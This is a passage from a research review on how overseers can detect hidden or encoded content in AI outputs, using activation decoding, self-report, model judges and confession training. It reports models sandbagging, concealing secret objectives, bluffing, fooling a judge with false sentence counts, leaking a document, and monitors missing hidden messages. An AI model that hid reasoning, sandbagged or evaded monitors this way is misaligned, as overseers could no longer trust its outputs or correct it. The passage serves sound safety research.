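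These trials are weak evidence because they were few and informal and used words taken out of context. The words may also have no meaning, in which case o3 had nothing to explain. Participants in an online discussion, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, disagree about whether newer models still write this way. One points out that published samples of reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same odd words.

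An earlier proposal by Schulz, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), suggests training a copy of a reasoning model to translate the original's reasoning into readable text. A copy is a sensible choice because it has learned whatever code the original uses. But a fluent translation could still be wrong, and checking it would require passages whose meaning is already known.

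### Reading coded reasoning from activations

Investigators may not need the model's explanation if they can read its activations. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. For training data, they converted the reasoning in about 85,500 of the model's own responses to the cipher and left the final answers in English. The trained model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born.

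Fang and Marks used the logit lens, which shows the words a model's earlier layers favour, to recover the reasoning without using the cipher. While the model was spelling out a word in ROT-13, its later middle layers often favoured the English word. The method worked best around layer 58. The researchers collected these words, dropped repetitions and kept only those with a strong enough signal. A small language model then turned the list into readable paragraphs, and a larger one scored how closely they matched the real reasoning.

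The reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only the strong signals improved them further. In both printed examples, however, the reconstruction added details that were not in the original reasoning. Asked about the birthplace of the US secretary of state in 2009, the model had correctly reasoned about Hillary Clinton, Illinois and Springfield. The reconstruction reached the same answer but began with Condoleezza Rice and George W. Bush. In the other example, the model had reasoned only that the astronaut Sally Ride was born in California, but the reconstruction also gave Sacramento as her birthplace. Some of these errors came from the small model that tidied the text, not from the activations.

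Fang and Marks chose an easy case. Their model learned to encrypt reasoning that it had first written in English, so its middle layers may still have represented the reasoning in English. A code that develops through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, can describe activations that don't correspond to a single word. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the tool's developers found the descriptions informative for three Claude models, but the descriptions also contained false statements about the text the model was reading. The tool can reveal things a model has learned to hide. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested it on models trained to keep a word secret.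 For six of the words, including "moon" and "flag", the tool named the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had been trained to read, so an investigator who looks at only one layer could miss the word.

The details are again less reliable than the gist. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent versions of itself containing one to four false claims in only 56–64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Training on reconstruction alone may not solve this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that such training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also adds more unsupported details. A different training method kept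 the usefulness and limited the growth in false details.

### Why a code is easier to decode than an accidental trace

A reader who knows the rule can often learn a hidden value from a single mark in the text, because the writer put the mark there to be read. The reader of the biased digit list needed about a thousand digits, even though they knew both writers' habits. The sender and receiver of a deliberate message can also check whether it was read correctly. No one chose a meaning for an accidental trace, so the reader has to infer what caused it.

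Even an obvious code can be hard for a model to read without the decoding rule. *Rashid* (2026) reports that a model told to undo an unknown letter substitution in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts scored below 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text that runs from 0 to 100. The model kept guessing that the original language was English. A stronger model that could run programs to count letters might do much better, but it would still need to detect or be told that the text was a cipher.

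A reader first has to suspect that a text contains a disguised message or accidental trace. A monitoring model that did not know the encoding scheme rated most of Schulz and colleagues' hidden messages as ordinary text, although the researchers note that it could have decoded them if it had known the scheme. Suspicion can also mislead, because someone who tries enough decoding rules on a long text will eventually find a "message" by chance. Tailor and colleagues risked this error when they added patterns to their program after looking at the texts, so they tested those patterns on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches.

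Amram's experiments gave the models reason to suspect a hidden message but no instructions for decoding it. The models saw both candidate prompts, but neither explained how a love of owls changes a list of numbers.

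## What this means for overseers who question models about their outputs

In many experiments on self-report, half of the trials contain something hidden, but almost all of a deployed model's outputs contain nothing worth reporting. An overseer can ask the model whether an output contains anything hidden, have a copy of the model judge the output, or train the model in advance to admit its faults.

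### Asking whether an output hides anything

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 outputs carry hidden content and that the model reports it 20% of the time, which was Claude Opus 4.1's best rate of detecting injected concepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Opus raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but its false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At those rates, an overseer would receive about 20 correct reports and 300 false ones.

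At these rates, the overseer gets 0.20 × 100 = 20 true reports and 0.03 × 9,900 = 297 false ones, so about 6% of the reports are correct. The model reports nothing for 80 outputs with hidden content and 9,603 without it, so the lack of a report lowers the chance of hidden content only from 1% to about 0.8%.

The rates come from a different task, concept injection, at its most favourable settings. Rates for unintended traces in text could well be worse. Some of the models that Amram questioned answered at close to chance, so an overseer would learn little from their answers.

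The table shows how the outcome depends on the rates. The last row uses the rates that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports for Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed.

| Case | Hidden content reported | False alarms | True reports | False reports | Reports that are correct | Chance of hidden content after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, cautious assumption | 20% | 3% | 20 | 297 | 6% | 0.83% |
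| Opus 4.1, optimistic assumption | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 67% | 0.80% |
| Gemma with refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 64 | 723 | 8% | 0.39% |

How much an overseer can trust a model's report of encoded information depends largely on how often the model raises false alarms. A developer who wants credible reports therefore needs to test the model on many clean outputs. It takes about 3,000 trials without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%. When the model reports nothing, the value of that answer depends on the detection rate, so it will remain uninformative as long as the model misses four cases in five.

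Even under the cautious assumption, the reports are useful as a filter. A random sample of 317 outputs would include about three with hidden content, while the 317 reported ones contain 20. But overseers need some way to confirm a report other than rereading the output, because a trait such as a love of owls isn't visible in a list of numbers.

An overseer can also ask a model about its general behavior and combine many answers. Shenoy and colleagues applied their introspection adapter to two models trained to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test). With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single such answer raises the chance that the model is sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%. With a hundred answers from one model, the overseer could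 easily tell a rate of 33% from one of 16%, but would first have to check that individual models that don't sandbag all stay near 16%.

### Using a copy as judge or monitor

Developers often have a model check its own work, and the result depends on where in the conversation the work appears. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 write fixes for real programming problems and rate their correctness, and compared its ratings with the results of automated tests. When a fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from failing fixes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in GPT-5's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in a single turn. The ratings rose mostly for fixes that did not work.

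The same bias affected judgements of risk. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. In another setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the project's files. Simply telling a model that it had written the code changed its average rating by only about half a point out of ten, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

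A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could easily miss the problem, because the monitor may look more reliable than it will be when it checks its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as if they were its own, its AUC stayed at 0.99.

Khullar and colleagues conclude that developers can avoid most of the bias by moving the work into a new conversation. But the new conversation lacks the activations stored while the model did the work, and those are the main reason to expect the model to know more than an outside reader. So a new conversation is better for rating an output, but questions about the instruction or plan behind it are better asked in the original.

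A copy of the model in a new conversation may still recognise the writing and favour it. St. Amand and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. Each model answered the instructions and then ranked its own answers among those of other models. After training to pick out its own text from pairs, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts had smaller effects, of 0.14 and 0.37 places.

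By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training. Yet it chose its own text more often when it only had to pick the better of two answers. The researchers suggest that the result may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, had trouble applying what it had learned from two-way choices to a ranking.

To check whether the training had only made the judges more sensitive to style in general, the researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Each judge came to favor the text it had learned to claim, which is good evidence that recognition can cause bias. The experiment did not test whether the rankings became less accurate.

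The evidence that untrained judges favour themselves is weaker than it first appeared. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between judges' recognition of their own answers and their preference for those answers when the answers were wrong. But a judge that gets a question wrong may choose its wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

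To separate the two explanations, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than for other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings that the paper re-examined lost statistical significance under this comparison.

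Even without favouritism, a copy of the model is unlikely to flag text as odd if the text results from a trait that training built into the weights, because the copy has the same trait.

### Training a model to confess

Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, when a system message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce that reward. OpenAI used this procedure in 25% of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

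In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of faults the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of answers, but 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

OpenAI also tested training with a judge that was easy to fool. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to mislead the judge by putting false counts such as "(12)" after its sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

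Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because telling the truth is usually easier than making up a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so tricking the judge earns more reward on average. In the confession, however, the model can point to the trick, so honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

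This argument only works if the model knows what it did. According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed faults occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed a mistake. A list of numbers with slightly too many 8s would be an extreme case. The list follows every instruction the confession would mention, and the model has no evidence of a fault to present. The judge has no labels showing the true answer, so it would probably reward a sincere statement that the model had complied.

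Two results from the follow-up suggest that models find it harder to confess motives and influences than actions. In one test, a model had a reason to sandbag, because the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. In other tests, a monitoring model judged whether something such as a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, and it often did worse with the model's confession than with its written reasoning. Barak and colleagues note that these tests do not suit confessions well, since being influenced by a hint is not necessarily a fault, but the same is true of leaving an unintended trace.

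Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) give more direct evidence in *Spilling the Beans* that such training teaches a model to report what it already knows. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. The trained model next carried out long tasks with a secret instruction, such as to book flights only with one expensive airline. When asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 and false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

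The researchers then repeated the training with hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its wrong answers false mostly eliminated the improvement in admitting secret objectives. Training it to call them true, which was incorrect but matched what it seemed to believe, restored most of the improvement. The model apparently carried over a habit of saying what it believed to the new tasks, which would not help it find a trace it had failed to notice.

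The secret instruction was also in the system prompt, and the model admitted to the instruction whether or not it had followed it. The admissions therefore reflect the prompt and are weak evidence of what the outputs contain. Li and colleagues add that the method may not work for an objective that a model learned in training and cannot put into words.

Their training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with the user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this kind of side effect by training the honest reporter as a separate LoRA adapter, which is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Developers can then make the reporter as cautious as they like without affecting the model that people use.

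### Telling inability from unwillingness

A model that denies hiding anything may be unable to find the hidden content or unwilling to mention it. The overseer needs to know which, because better incentives can help only if the model is unwilling. An overseer can test this by changing the model's willingness to answer while keeping its information the same, or by comparing it with a model that has no reason to conceal anything.

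When a model denies detecting anything, an overseer can use a prefill, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model finish it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used the prefill "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" with Gemma. A model that can name the concept only after this opening has the information but does not report it otherwise. However, the opening also makes a model name something when it has nothing to report, so the overseer has to compare its answers with those from trials without an injection.

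Prefills can fail even when the model's prompt contains the information. When Li and colleagues began Claude Sonnet 4's answer with a phrase such as "My secret objective is", the model revealed every detail of the objective. But when the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the model gave that story in at least 97% of trials. GPT-4.1 revealed nothing when the researchers inserted an admission into its earlier turn, although its prompt contained the secret and the trained version could state it.

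Light training can also reveal information that a model has but does not report. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments, an adapter that made only a rank-1 change to a single layer worked 68.9% as well as the full one, which suggests that much of the information was already easy to reach. They also tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to conceal this. The Llama model reported 2 of 52 such behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, the aim all these behaviours shared.

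In a test closer to the problem of hidden codes, Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer were encrypted. The adapter led seven of them to report at least once that they complied with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. The researchers explain that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models never learned to produce it themselves. An overseer would have learned that something was wrong but not how the messages were hidden.

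Improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was concealing something, because the training may have taught it something new. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that were sandbagging. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an overseer needs honest models for comparison.

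Overseers can also check a model's activations. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that learned to bluff when reinforcement learning rewarded verdicts that nobody could verify. In one setting, a probe fitted before this training could still read the truth from the activations after the model's answers had become dishonest. The model still had the information, which suggests it was unwilling to report it. But probes for deception vary between models and work poorly on kinds of deception they were not trained on, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

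These tests suggest that models fail to report injected concepts and traces in text for different reasons. With injected concepts, much of the failure comes from learned reluctance, since Gemma reported far more of them once researchers had removed its refusals. With traces in text, models are more likely unable to report them. GPT-4.1 had no obvious reason to conceal Olmo's secret instructions, yet it could not identify them either.

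### When to ask and when to measure

The best argument for asking a model is that it takes only one extra message and requires neither access to the weights nor a list of candidate traits. Self-reports can also track real changes in a model, as Vaugrante and colleagues found for harmful behaviour. With training, self-reports can even outperform tools that read activations. On the AuditBench models, which have learned to deny their hidden behaviour, an investigating agent with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examined the model's internals.

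Those successes concern broad behaviours that training has built into a model. Measurement has worked better than questioning for finding faint traces in particular outputs. PHLE can separate writers that models cannot tell apart when asked, and SALVE can suggest a trait when the overseer has no candidate traits in mind.

Reading a model's probabilities also reveals changes too small to see in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% directly from Qwen's probabilities. An overseer would need roughly 40,000 answers in each condition to detect that rise by sampling answers alone.

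An overseer who relies on measurement needs access to probabilities or activations, which outside users of commercial models often lack, and enough text for weak evidence to add up. The overseer also needs examples of known origin, because a probe or a likelihood score can support the wrong conclusion on unfamiliar material.

Overseers also need to be careful when they use a detector in training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compared two detectors of cheating on programming tasks, using each as a penalty during training. In one comparison, the detector based on self-reports gave honest solutions an average cheating score of 0.30, while the one trained on actual behaviour gave them 0.007. A model trained against the self-report detector would have lost reward for honest work.

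Good records can make some of this inference unnecessary. A developer who has kept the system prompt can read a hidden instruction there instead of inferring it from the text. If the developer has also kept the model that wrote the text, they can compute its exact probabilities, which revealed far more than PHLE did in Amram's experiments.

Records of which model wrote a dataset are useful even when no detector finds anything in it. Subliminal learning is most consistent between closely related models, so a developer who sees that the text came from a close relative of the student model knows before training that the risk is higher than usual. The developer can't learn from the records about a trait that nobody knew the teacher had, but can use them to identify which model to investigate.
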